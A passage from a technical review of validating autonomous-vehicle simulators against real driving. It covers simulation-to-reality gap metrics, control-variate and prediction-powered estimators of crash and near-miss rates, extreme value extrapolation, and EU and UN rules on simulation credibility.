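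The algorithm uses the recording's labels, which give each object's type, position and direction. It tries every way of matching the recorded objects to the objects in the program. It checks each match one property at a time, using a solver that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities can all hold at once. It rejects the match at the first property the program could not have produced.

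The team tested the algorithm on 700 images from the nuScenes dataset, using five scene descriptions. It found every image that three human searchers had agreed on, and several that they had overlooked. It returned 58 images for pedestrians in a junction, but 8 were wrong because people labelled as in the junction were on the pavement beside it. Neither the searchers nor the algorithm found an example of the fifth scene, a car cutting in from the right.

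Such a check can show more when there are more matches. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 30% of simulated scenes. If it finds the pedestrian in all of 50 independent real matches, its real miss rate is below about 6% at 95% confidence, and the simulated failure is largely an artefact of the simulation. With only two matches, a detector that misses 30% of pedestrians in reality has a 49% chance of finding both.

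Those descriptions cover a single moment, but *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to behaviour over time, such as a car that follows its lane and then swerves around a stopped vehicle. A recording matches if its starting scene fits the program and if, for a chosen number of consecutive steps, the program could have produced each road user's manoeuvres from the recorded positions. In a small test with four scenarios and five videos for each, the algorithm was more accurate and far faster than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two general-purpose models from 2024.

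Searching recordings is much cheaper than rebuilding scenes on a track, but recorded traffic does not react to the tested car. A recording can therefore show whether the detector fails or the first plan is bad, but not whether the car would have crashed. Recordings will also often lack very rare scenes. A kind of scene that occurs once in a million has a 61% chance of being absent from the 487,000 training scenes of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Because the search starts from failures in the simulator, it cannot find failures that the simulator does not produce.

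### Risk Estimation Fidelity

The checks so far compare individual scenes. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates, and call their criterion Risk Estimation Fidelity. Let $\hat\theta^s$ be the failure probability estimated from simulated scenarios and $\hat\theta^r$ the one estimated from real scenarios by the same method. The simulator meets the criterion for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a confidence level $1-\alpha$ if

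$$\Pr\big(|\hat\theta^s-\hat\theta^r|<\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

In their example, the failure is a near miss. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%), so the simulated rate is 1.15 percentage points lower. The standard error is 0.81 points for the real rate and 0.33 for the simulated one, which combine to 0.88 for the difference. Suppose the tolerance is 2 points (0.02). A normal distribution centred on −1.15 with a standard deviation of 0.88 has 83% of its probability between −2 and 2. The criterion requires 95%, so the simulator does not meet it.

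Zhao and colleagues then double the number of simulated scenarios and suppose this gives 102 near misses in 4,000. The probability rises to 91%, which is still too low. Most of that gain comes from the slightly higher rate they assume for the larger sample. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, 4,000 scenarios would have given 84%, and an unlimited number only 85%, because the size of the real sample limits the probability. With the original 2,000 simulated scenarios, about 2,100 real ones would be enough to pass if both rates stayed the same.

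They then improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and passes with 95.1% when compared with the same 500 real scenarios as before. Repeatedly adjusting a simulator until it agrees with one small sample partly fits it to chance variation in that sample. The 17 near misses in those 500 scenarios are compatible with a real rate between 2.1% and 5.4%. The final comparison should use real scenarios that played no part in the adjustments.

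A simulator can also pass the test and still be less accurate than its later estimates appear. Zhao and colleagues later simulate 50,000 scenarios and obtain a rate of 2.83%, plus or minus 0.15 percentage points, but that interval covers only the simulator's sampling error. The tolerance in the test the simulator passed is about 14 times as wide.

### The same test for a failure of one in a million

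Now suppose the failure is a crash with a real probability of 1 in a million per scenario. There is a 99.95% chance that the 500 real scenarios contain no crash, and 2,000 scenarios from a good simulator will almost certainly contain none either. Both estimates are then zero, as are their difference and its calculated standard error, so the simulator passes at any tolerance. A simulator that can never produce a crash passes too. A simulator that puts the risk at 1 in a million would usually pass even if the real risk were 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher, because there would still be a 95% chance that the 500 real scenarios contain no crash.

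The normal approximation is invalid with so few failures, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, but a better formula would still need more data. Showing that the simulated risk is within 50% of the real risk requires a tolerance of 0.0000005. Even if the simulator were exactly right and its crash rate were known perfectly, this would take about 15 million real scenarios, enough to contain about 15 crashes. That many real scenarios would already give the crash rate to within about 50% without a simulator.

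Zhao and colleagues point out that a failed test is good evidence that the simulator is inaccurate or the real sample is unusual. They recommend repeating the test as real driving data accumulates after release.

For rare failures, they propose a Bayesian version but leave it to future work. An assessor would first estimate the probability that the simulator does not understate the risk, based on the quality of its physical models and its development, then update that estimate with the test results. If the assessor ended up, say, 95% sure that the real risk is no higher than the simulated one, they could use existing statistical methods to apply the simulated evidence to the real car.

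The conclusion would depend heavily on the initial belief. Suppose the simulator gives a crash risk of 1 in a million per scenario, and the assessor is 90% sure that this is right but gives a 10% chance to a real risk of 2 in a million. After 100,000 real scenarios without a crash, that 10% falls only to 9.1%. If the alternative had been a risk of 1 in 10,000, the same scenarios would have almost ruled it out. Real driving can therefore rule out large errors, but ruling out an error of a factor of two before millions of scenarios have accumulated requires knowledge about the simulator itself.

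### Same ranking, same verdict, same rate

A simulated test programme can agree with a real one in three ways. It can rank several driving systems in the same order, give the same pass or fail result in each scenario, or produce the same failure rate. An estimate of crash risk needs the failure rates to match, and neither of the other kinds of agreement provides that.

*Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers tested nine navigation programs on a small robot and in a simulation built from a scan of its laboratory. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, and the simulator ranked nine pairs of programs in the wrong order. After the researchers tuned the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844. That is a large improvement for choosing the best program, but correlation ignores scale, so it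 could be 1 even if every simulated failure rate were ten times too low.

For verdicts, suppose a developer draws scenarios from the operational distribution and runs each once in reality and once in simulation. Let $b$ be the share that fail only in simulation (false alarms) and $c$ the share that fail only in reality (missed failures). Failures that occur in both cancel out of the difference between the two rates, so

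$$\theta_{\text{sim}}-\theta_{\text{real}} = b-c$$

while the verdicts disagree in a share $b+c$ of the scenarios. Few disagreements therefore guarantee a small absolute error, but not a small relative one. If a car fails in 2 of a million real scenarios and never in simulation, the verdicts agree in 99.9998% of cases and the simulated risk is zero.

A simulator that correctly predicts whether the car will fail in every scenario can still produce the wrong failure rate if it generates the scenarios in the wrong proportions. For example, the car in the first section that was weak at unprotected left turns was three times as likely to fail in the city with more of them.

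Similar failure rates also don't imply that individual runs have the same outcome. Across all rows of the small-car table, the cars failed in 7 of 29 real runs and 5 of 29 simulated ones, which is too few runs to distinguish the two rates. But none of the runs that failed in reality also failed in simulation. The simulator also got the ranking of the two driving systems wrong. In simulation, the camera network failed in 5 of 13 runs and the modular system in none of 16, while in reality they failed about equally often (3 of 13 and 4 of 16).

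Chance also complicates the comparison of verdicts. The modular system failed in half of its real runs on the hard course. In a perfect simulator it would also fail half the time, but not necessarily in the same runs, so single paired runs would disagree half the time. When repeats of a scenario can end differently, a fair comparison has to repeat it both in simulation and in reality, then compare the failure rates.

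### False alarms and missed failures

Zhao and colleagues consider false alarms tolerable and missed failures potentially catastrophic, and suggest changing their criterion to reflect this. That is clearly right for deciding whether to release a car, but engineers who respond to false alarms may make the car brake for dangers that don't exist. False alarms can also hide missed failures in a risk estimate, because only the difference between $b$ and $c$ affects the rate.

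Missed failures are much harder to check for than false alarms. A developer can check for false alarms by repeating the few simulated failures in real tests. Finding a missed failure requires real tests of scenarios in which the simulated car did not fail, which are nearly all of the scenarios. Showing with 95% confidence that at most one in a million of these fails in reality would take about 3 million real tests without a failure. At the 10 to 15 minutes per run that Fremont and colleagues needed, this would take about 70 years of continuous testing on one track.

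Because so many scenarios pass in simulation, missed failures can outnumber false alarms even if they are a small share of the passes. In track tests by Fremont and colleagues, 3 of 8 runs of simulated failures were false alarms, and only 1 of 15 runs of safe variants was a missed failure. But 98% of the 1,294 variants were safe in simulation, so if the track results applied to all of them, the real share of unsafe variants would be nearly 8% instead of 2%. This is probably too high, because 10 of the 15 runs used variants chosen for being close to unsafe ones. The other five used clearly safe variants and had no failures, but five runs are too few to rule out even a 40% failure rate.

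A more practical way to check for missed failures is to rebuild each real crash and near miss in the simulator and count how many it reproduces. This avoids a long search through safe scenarios, but it requires a good reconstruction of each event and, for a new software version, some assurance that the old events are still relevant.

Combining simulators changes the balance between false alarms and missed failures. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) counts a failure of a lane-keeping system only if two simulators agree on it. This predicted failures better than either simulator alone, but the failures were in a third simulator, a software model of a 1:16 scale car, not in a real vehicle. Requiring agreement removes false alarms but misses more failures. A developer who worries mainly about missed failures would instead investigate a failure in either simulator.

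### What the field tests

The October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that researchers seldom compare simulated and real outcomes. The team screened 4,195 publications and kept 235 studies that measure the reality gap in driving tests or try to reduce it. They grouped the studies by what each measured, and a study could fall into several groups.

| What the study measured | Studies (of 235) |
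|---|---|
| Sensor data or detections | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | 34 |
| – of these, collision rates | 26 |
| – of these, pass/fail results or how often a human took over | 8 |

Only three studies covered sensor data, behaviour, dynamics and safety outcomes together. Most studies, 179 in all, propose a way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, but 15 of those include no substantive test of whether the proposal works. No study focused mainly on localisation, the car's estimate of its own position, although a wrong estimate can put a car in the wrong lane. Learned simulators make up a small part of this literature, with six studies using neural rendering and seven using traffic models trained by imitation or reinforcement learning.

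Outsiders can rarely reanalyse the results, because 188 of the studies (80%) released no code, data or other material. The review covers peer-reviewed work published since 2018 and leaves out industrial reports, so developers may have made many paired comparisons that are missing from it.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired runs that report all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and in reality, and that separate routine scenarios from borderline ones, where the car barely passes or fails. A small simulator error is most likely to change the result in borderline scenarios, so testing them reveals errors in the fewest runs. To estimate a failure rate from such a collection, an assessor would still have to weight both groups by how often they occur on real roads.

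## Correcting simulated estimates with a small number of real drives

Paired tests measure a simulator's error, so a developer can also use them to correct the simulated estimate. The many simulated runs provide most of the precision, and a few real drives remove the bias. This works well for quantities that vary on every drive, such as the distance to the nearest car, but much less well for crashes.

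### The control-variate estimator

Let $F$ be the result of a scenario in reality and $G$ the result of the same scenario in simulation. Each can be a measurement, or 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A developer has $n$ paired scenarios, with both results, and $k$ further scenarios with only a simulated result $G'$. The estimate of the real average is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i+\beta\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\right)$$

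The first term is the average of the real results. The bracket compares the simulated near-miss rate in the extra scenarios with the rate in the paired ones. If the rate is higher in the extra scenarios, the paired ones were probably milder than usual, so the formula raises the estimate above the real average. The factor $\beta$ sets the size of this adjustment. Both averages in the bracket have the same expected value, so for any fixed $\beta$ the estimate is unbiased, however inaccurate the simulator is. Statisticians call $G$ a control variate.

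The paired and extra scenarios are independent samples, so the variance is

$$\frac1n\big[\mathrm{Var}(F)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\big]+\frac{\beta^2}{k}\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives the best value, $\beta=\frac{k}{n+k}\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)/\mathrm{Var}(G)$. Substituting it gives the result that *Sim2Val* proves:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{n+k}\,\rho^2\right)$$

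Here $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If it is 1, the variance is $\mathrm{Var}(F)/(n+k)$, so each extra simulated drive is worth as much as a real one. With unlimited simulation, the variance falls to $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(F)/n$. Each real drive is then worth about five real drives without simulation if the correlation is 0.9, but only about 1.3 if it is 0.5.

Control variates can also speed up estimates within a simulator. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) used them in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* to make simulated crash-rate estimates about ten times more efficient. They used no real drives, so their method reduces sampling error but not simulator bias.

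### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference solves the same problem for machine-learning predictions, where a model can label millions of cases cheaply but people can check only a few. For an average, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the estimator

$$\hat\mu_{\text{PPI}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-G_i)$$

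Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the simulated average and adds the average error found in the paired tests, known as the rectifier. Rearranging the terms shows that this is the control-variate estimator with $\beta=1$. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), adds a tuning parameter that serves as $\beta$. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a control-variate method and notes that survey statisticians already had equivalent estimators.

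Suppose a developer wants to know how often a car has a near miss. In 500 scenarios run both in reality and in simulation, the car has 20 near misses in reality and 30 in simulation, and 15 of the scenarios produce a near miss in both. In 20,000 further simulated scenarios, it has 1,300 near misses.

| Method | Estimated near-miss rate | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 6.5% | 0.17 |
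| 500 real drives alone | 4.0% | 0.88 |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\beta=1$ | 4.5% | 0.91 |
| Control variate, $\beta=0.48$ | 4.2% | 0.71 |

The simulation alone is precise but biased. With $\beta=1$, the corrected estimate is slightly less precise than the estimate from the real drives alone, because the simulator's 20 errors add as much variation as the 20 real near misses. The simulator reproduced 15 of those near misses, but it missed the other 5 and produced 15 false alarms. The correlation between simulated and real outcomes is 0.59, and with the best $\beta$ the 500 pairs are as precise as about 760 real drives.

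### Savings in practice

*Sim2Val*, from NVIDIA, tested the method on real drives. The team rebuilt recorded events in a neural reconstruction simulator and reran them with the same driving system. For intersections, they had 138 paired events and 781 additional simulated ones. Real and simulated values of the closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. The corrected estimate was as precise as one from 807 real events, which reduced the variance by 82.9% compared with using the 138 real events alone. A perfect simulator would have raised the equivalent number of real events to at most 919, the total number of events. On curvy roads, with 75 pairs, the variance fell by 69.5%.

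A correlation this high is easier to reach for an average distance than for dangerous events. The average closest distance at intersections was about 10 metres, so most of these encounters were probably uneventful, and a car that repeats an uneventful drive will pass other vehicles at nearly the same distance. Another *Sim2Val* experiment used a simulation without feedback, which needs little computing, to predict the results of a closed-loop one. The correlation was only about 0.43 for whether the time to collision fell below one second at an intersection. With that experiment's 565 pairs and 1,320 extra runs, the formula gives a variance reduction of just 13%.

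When the correlation is low, a developer can train a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and a description of the scene. *Sim2Val* tested this on a four-legged robot, whose real and simulated errors in following speed commands had a correlation of only 0.07. The model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.62 with the real errors. But training the model used 40 to 50 of the 200 pairs of real and simulated results, so the variance of the estimate fell by only 6%.

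In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used prediction-powered inference to test robot arms. Their method, SureSim, draws a set of test situations at random, simulates all of them and repeats a random subset on the real robot. One robot had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested how well it handled about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

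With 60 paired trials and 700 additional simulations, the correlation was 0.72 and SureSim saved just over 25% of the real trials. The variance formula predicts a saving of nearly half. SureSim saves less because it fixes $\beta$ at 1 and uses wider intervals that are valid for any number of trials. A second control system, with a correlation of 0.59, saved just over 20%. Without that system's hardest starting position, the correlation dropped to −0.05 and simulation did not save any real trials.

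Both methods need the same scenario to be run in reality and in simulation. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by training a network to predict a test result from the camera image and the car's motion. The network can train on data from other countries, older software or simulations, because the method uses its errors on a sample from the target setting to correct the estimate. Each error is measured with a version of the network that did not train on that test, since errors on training data tend to be too small.

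In one experiment, Luo and colleagues used earlier results from the United States to help estimate how far a planner's three-second predictions were from recorded drives in Germany, which reduced the variance of the estimate by 15% to 20%. In another, they combined 200 test runs of a new planner with 1,000 runs of each of five predecessors. This reduced the variance by 38.4%, making the 200 runs as informative as about 325 runs alone. Neither experiment shows how many real drives *X4Val* would save in estimating how a car performs on the road, because the first compared plans with recordings without letting the planner drive, and the second took its "real" results from a closed-loop simulator.

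### Conditions for a valid correction

Both the paired scenarios and the extra simulated ones have to come from the operational distribution. Suppose the simulator understates the near-miss rate by 5 percentage points at night and is accurate by day. If 10% of real driving happens at night, the right correction is 0.5 points. If engineers choose night drives for half of their pairs because they are more interesting, the measured correction is 2.5 points. They can fix this by multiplying the weight of each night pair by 0.2 and each day pair by 1.8, but reweighting works only for conditions whose real frequencies they know. *Sim2Val* acknowledges that developers often favor interesting conditions when they collect data.

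Both halves of each pair must also use the same version of the driving system. If the real drives used older software than the simulated ones, the correction mixes the simulator's error with the effect of the update. A new version has no pairs until it has been driven on the road, so this method cannot correct its estimate before then. *X4Val* can use data from older versions to help train the predictor, but it still needs results from the current version for the correction.

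The correction also assumes that the simulator is equally accurate in the paired and the extra scenarios, which may not hold for rebuilt scenes. In a paired scene, the tested software drove the recording car, so it will probably stay close to the recorded path in simulation. If a person or older software drove in the extra scenes, the tested car will leave the recorded path more often, and rendered images get worse away from that path. The correction is then based on the scenes where the simulator is most accurate. A simulator can also look more accurate than it is if its developers tuned it on the paired drives. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show that it makes confidence intervals too narrow.

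Finally, the interval has to be valid for the number of real drives available. Estimating the best $\beta$ from a few pairs adds error. Mani and colleagues show that for normally distributed results, tuning $\beta$ helps only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, or 0.24 for 20 pairs. In their test on protein data with 20 labelled cases, the usual interval contained the true value only 87% of the time, although the correlation was 0.81. In an experiment that used one simulator in place of reality, Badithela and colleagues found that the more simulated runs they added, the less often *Sim2Val*'s intervals contained the true value. SureSim's intervals avoid this problem, but they reduce the number of real tests needed by less.

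The usual confidence intervals are even less reliable when events are rare. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, estimated the share of fraudulent card payments in a set of 142,404, of which 223 were fraudulent. Checking 2.5% of the payments at random finds only five or six frauds. Intervals meant to contain the true share 95% of the time did so 92.1% of the time with prediction-powered inference, but only 63% to 82% of the time with three methods that used a model's predictions to choose which payments to check. The model assigned some frauds a low probability of being fraudulent, so these methods rarely checked them. A sample that misses such cases gives an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small. Developers risk the same mistake if they choose real test drives according to where the simulator predicts trouble, and crashes are far rarer than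 these frauds.

### Paired drives without a crash

Suppose a simulator estimates a car's crash risk as 1 in a million per scenario, based on 100 million rollouts, and 10,000 paired scenarios contain no crash in reality or in simulation. Prediction-powered inference adds a correction of zero, so the estimate stays at 1 in a million. The paired errors are all zero, so they add nothing to the estimated variance, and the calculated 95% interval is 0.8 to 1.2 in a million. Tuning $\beta$ does not help, because the real results never vary. The estimated covariance is therefore zero, which makes $\beta$ zero and gives an estimated risk of zero with a calculated standard error of zero.

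The actual uncertainty comes from crashes that the simulator misses, since the real risk can exceed the simulated one only by their share. With no missed crashes in $n$ pairs, the rule of three limits that share only to about $3/n$. Hence, at 95% confidence,

$$\theta_{\text{real}}\le\theta_{\text{sim}}+\frac3n$$

For 10,000 pairs, this upper bound is 301 in a million. The real drives alone give a bound of 300 in a million, so adding the simulator does not lower it.

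The method saves real driving once the pairs contain crashes. If the true risk is 2 in a million, estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes 50 million real scenarios, with about 100 crashes. A simulator whose crashes have a correlation of 0.9 with the real ones would reduce this to 9.5 million real scenarios, with about 19 crashes. If its overall crash rate were right, the simulator would have to reproduce about 90% of the individual real crashes to reach that correlation. Confirming the correlation would require a reasonable number of real crashes to replay. A fleet like Waymo's has them, but many come from earlier versions of its software.

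### Near misses as substitutes

One proposed way around this limit is to correct the simulator on events that are common enough to observe, such as near misses, and infer the crash risk from them. If every crash begins as a near miss, the crash risk is a product:

$$P(\text{crash})=P(\text{near miss})\times P(\text{crash}\mid\text{near miss})$$

Suppose 100,000 paired scenarios contain 100 real near misses and no crashes. The estimated near-miss rate is 1 in 1,000, accurate to within about 20%. But 100 near misses without a crash show only that at most 3% of near misses become crashes. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound on the crash rate of 3 in 100,000, which is $3/n$ again. To get a tighter bound, the developer has to assume something about how near misses turn into crashes.

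Extreme value theory supplies such an assumption. It describes how the values beyond a high threshold are distributed. For crashes, the usual measure is the shortest time to collision in an encounter, and the analyst fits a curve to the encounters in which it falls below a threshold $\tau$, such as 1.5 seconds. A crash is the point where the time reaches zero. With the standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, the probability that such an encounter ends in a crash is

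$$R=\left(1+\frac{\xi\,\tau}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ and the shape $\xi$ come from the fit. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of near-miss measures, explains that extreme value theory estimates how likely a crash is by extrapolation, which counting near misses below a threshold cannot do by itself. The review cites studies that applied the theory to sensor data from self-driving cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

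The extrapolation is very sensitive to the shape parameter $\xi$. With the threshold $\tau$ at 1.5 seconds, $\sigma$ at 0.4 and $\xi$ at −0.25, about one in 65,000 encounters below the threshold ends in a crash. If $\xi$ is −0.20, about one in 1,000 does. If $\xi$ is −0.27, the curve ends before it reaches zero, which implies that crashes are impossible. Even with 1,000 encounters below the threshold, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.024. An error in $\sigma$ often partly offsets the error in $\xi$, but the crash probability can still easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

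### A test on five junctions in Leeds

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) used simulated near misses to predict the number of crashes per year at five junctions with traffic lights, then compared the predictions with police records. They simulated one hour of morning rush-hour traffic five times for each junction, using a learned traffic model trained on more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 19 countries.

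Counting the simulated crashes directly gave useless results. Three junctions had none, and the other two had rates equivalent to 1,752 and 47,304 crashes per year, compared with 0.67 and 2.67 in the police records. Near misses gave much better estimates. When Liu and colleagues fitted a curve to the near misses in each run and averaged the predictions, the results for all five junctions fell within the 95% intervals of the real crash rates. Simulated traffic that followed fixed rules gave predictions that were either zero or invalid. This suggests that a learned model can produce near misses realistic enough to estimate crash rates, even when its crashes are unrealistic.

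The test was lenient, though, because each junction had between one and eight crashes in three years, which makes the intervals wide. Predicting 1.5 crashes per year for every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. When the team used the same simulated traffic but pooled the five runs before fitting the curve, only three predictions fell within the intervals, and at one junction the prediction dropped from 1.79 crashes per year to 0.01. The team also scaled up the rush hour to all 8,760 hours of the year, which assumes that the roads are equally busy at all times.

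### When near misses and crashes have different causes

The Leeds study covered human drivers, for whom near misses and crashes often share a cause. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) treats some near-crashes as variations of crashes, because the same braking by the car ahead would lead to a crash if the driver behind reacted a little more slowly or braked less hard. Reaction times vary smoothly from person to person, so extending the curve from near misses to crashes is at least plausible.

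Self-driving software may not fail so gradually. Suppose a car always brakes with at least half a second to spare for the vehicles it detects, but fails to detect one vehicle in a million at all. A curve fitted to its near misses would end at half a second and predict no crashes, because the crashes come from undetected vehicles rather than from more extreme versions of the near misses. Extreme value theory also covers such mixtures, but the fit can reflect the rare detection failures only if the data include some.

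Near misses in paired real and simulated drives are still a useful check on a simulator. A developer can compare how often the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, 1 second and half a second in reality and in simulation. If the rates disagree at half a second, the simulated crash rate is unlikely to be right. Matching them is a harder test than matching average speeds. But 10,000 pairs contain about 100 examples of an event that happens once in 100 scenarios, and the comparison doesn't test whether the simulator is accurate for events that happen once in a million.

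For failures of detection, late detections are probably a better substitute for crashes than near misses are. In the earlier pedestrian example, real encounters could establish the rate of late detections, and track tests could measure how often a late detection leads to a crash. The developer would have to run the track tests in the conditions where late detections happen in real driving, and the result would cover only crashes caused by late detection.

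## What regulators require and developers disclose

When regulators decide whether a driverless car may go on sale, the car has not yet driven enough miles to establish its crash rate. They accept simulation as part of the evidence if the manufacturer can justify relying on the simulator. This justification, known as credibility assessment, covers the simulator's intended use, the correctness of its code, its agreement with physical tests, the uncertainty of its results, and the management of versions and data.

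### The European Union's requirements

The EU has had rules of this kind since 2022, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The table summarises these rules and gives an example of how a manufacturer might meet each one with a learned simulator.

| Part of the assessment | What the manufacturer has to provide | Example for a learned simulator |
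|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The purpose of the tests, and the simulator's scope, assumptions and known limits | Junctions in one city, by day, at up to 50 km/h |
| Verification | Checks of the code and of numerical errors, a search for inputs that cause unrealistic behaviour, and an analysis of which inputs matter most | Rollouts from thousands of unusual starting positions, checked for impossible braking |
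| Validation | Comparisons with the real world on chosen measures, such as detection rate, speed or time to collision | Paired tests of the whole simulator, plus separate tests of its traffic and its images |
| Uncertainty | Estimates of the errors from data, parameters and model structure, and their combined effect on the result | Results from several traffic models of different designs |
| Versions and data | A stored copy of every version used for approval, and a link from each result to its version | Saved network weights, random seeds and a list of the training recordings |

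The manufacturer collects all this in a simulation handbook. The approval authority reviews the handbook and may run its own physical tests. The outcome determines under what conditions the simulator's results count as evidence.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It added requirements for cars that park themselves, so that manufacturers can sell these cars in unlimited numbers. Other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The amendment left the simulation rules unchanged.

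### A tolerance that the manufacturer chooses

The EU regulation sets no numerical limit on the difference between simulated and real results. The manufacturer chooses the limit and has to justify it for the purpose of the test. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the voluntary guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that simulators vary too much for one set of thresholds to be meaningful. This is reasonable, since tests of automatic parking and motorway merging need different kinds of accuracy. But two manufacturers can therefore meet the same rule with very different simulators.

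The guidance offers a choice of measures. One of them, the Sprague–Geers metric, compares a real signal with a simulated one, such as the car's braking over time:

$$d=\sqrt{d_M^2+d_P^2},\qquad d_M=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i y_{\text{sim},i}^2}{\sum_i y_{\text{real},i}^2}}-1$$

Here $d_M$ is the error in the signal's size and $d_P$ is the error in its shape and timing. If the simulated car always brakes 10% harder than the real one, at the same moments, $d_M$ is 0.1, $d_P$ is zero and the total error is 10%. The total error is useful for checking a model of the brakes, but it does not measure how often the car fails to brake at all.

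The guidance also suggests statistical tests that start from the assumption that the simulator is accurate and reject it only if the data contradict it. A manufacturer can then pass by collecting very little data. Suppose a car keeps an average distance of 3 metres from a pedestrian in simulation. In five track runs the average is 2.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The test statistic is

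$$t=\frac{(3-2.5)\sqrt5}{0.8}\approx1.4$$

which is below the critical value of 2.8 for five runs, so the simulator passes. With the same average and spread over 20 runs, $t$ would be 2.8, above the critical value of 2.1, and the simulator would fail. After five runs, the real average could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5 metres at 95% confidence. A better rule would require the manufacturer to show that the difference is smaller than a stated tolerance, as Risk Estimation Fidelity does. Too little data would then count against the simulator.

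The regulation does suggest an indicative limit for the car itself of 1 death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the rule of three, showing this on the road would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the driverless distance that Waymo has reported. In a simulation made up of ten-second scenarios, the limit is one death in 3.6 billion scenarios. To show this in simulation, a manufacturer would need a simulator that is accurate for extremely rare events, but the regulation doesn't require the tolerance to apply to such events.

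The requirement to estimate uncertainty could partly close this gap. Manufacturers have to quantify the effect of their modelling assumptions, for example by comparing different kinds of model, and add a safety margin based on the result. Suppose one traffic model estimates 0.4 deaths per 10 million hours, which meets the limit, and an equally plausible one estimates three times as many, 1.2, which doesn't. (The same driving software had about three times as many collisions in Nexus as in AutoWorld.) An authority that took this requirement seriously would ask for evidence about which model is right before accepting the lower figure.

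### The United Nations rules

The UN also treats simulation as one of several kinds of evidence, alongside track tests and driving on public roads. Experts call this the multi-pillar approach. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new UN rules build on a 2022 framework and on later guidelines for testing automated vehicles. The rules require manufacturers to show that all three kinds of test are credible.

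The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the rules in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States support them. There are two texts with different legal effects:

- The Global Technical Regulation does not bind manufacturers until countries adopt it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator, explains that each participating country should start the process of adopting all or part of it, or explain in writing why it cannot.
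- The UN Regulation is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July 2026. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global text, says that manufacturers must understand their simulators well enough for others to rely on the results, and must know the simulators' limits. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. The main document is the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, including simulation results, that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

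The UN rules rely less on fixed thresholds than traditional vehicle regulations do. A co-chair of the group that drafted the UN rules says they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session report reproduced with UNECE's *Draft guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The guidance covers simulation credibility but adds no obligations. It was still a draft in mid-2026, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) scheduled a revised version for September.

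Under the UN rules, an automated car must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This makes crash rates harder to use as evidence, because national crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers. A simulator whose human drivers crash at the national rate would therefore set too lenient a benchmark.

Liu and colleagues describe two related industry standards: ISO 34502, a framework for scenario-based testing of hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, and UL 4600, a set of methods for assessing a safety case as a whole. A crash-rate estimate needs to account for both the vehicle's functions and its effect on the traffic around it, but Liu and colleagues object that such standards look only at the functions.

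### Whether the rules fit learned simulators

The EU's simulation rules do not mention learned models, but they apply to any simulation model, and most of the rules can be applied to a model that has no equations to inspect. An authority can compare a neural network's output with a track test, just as it would for a physics-based model.

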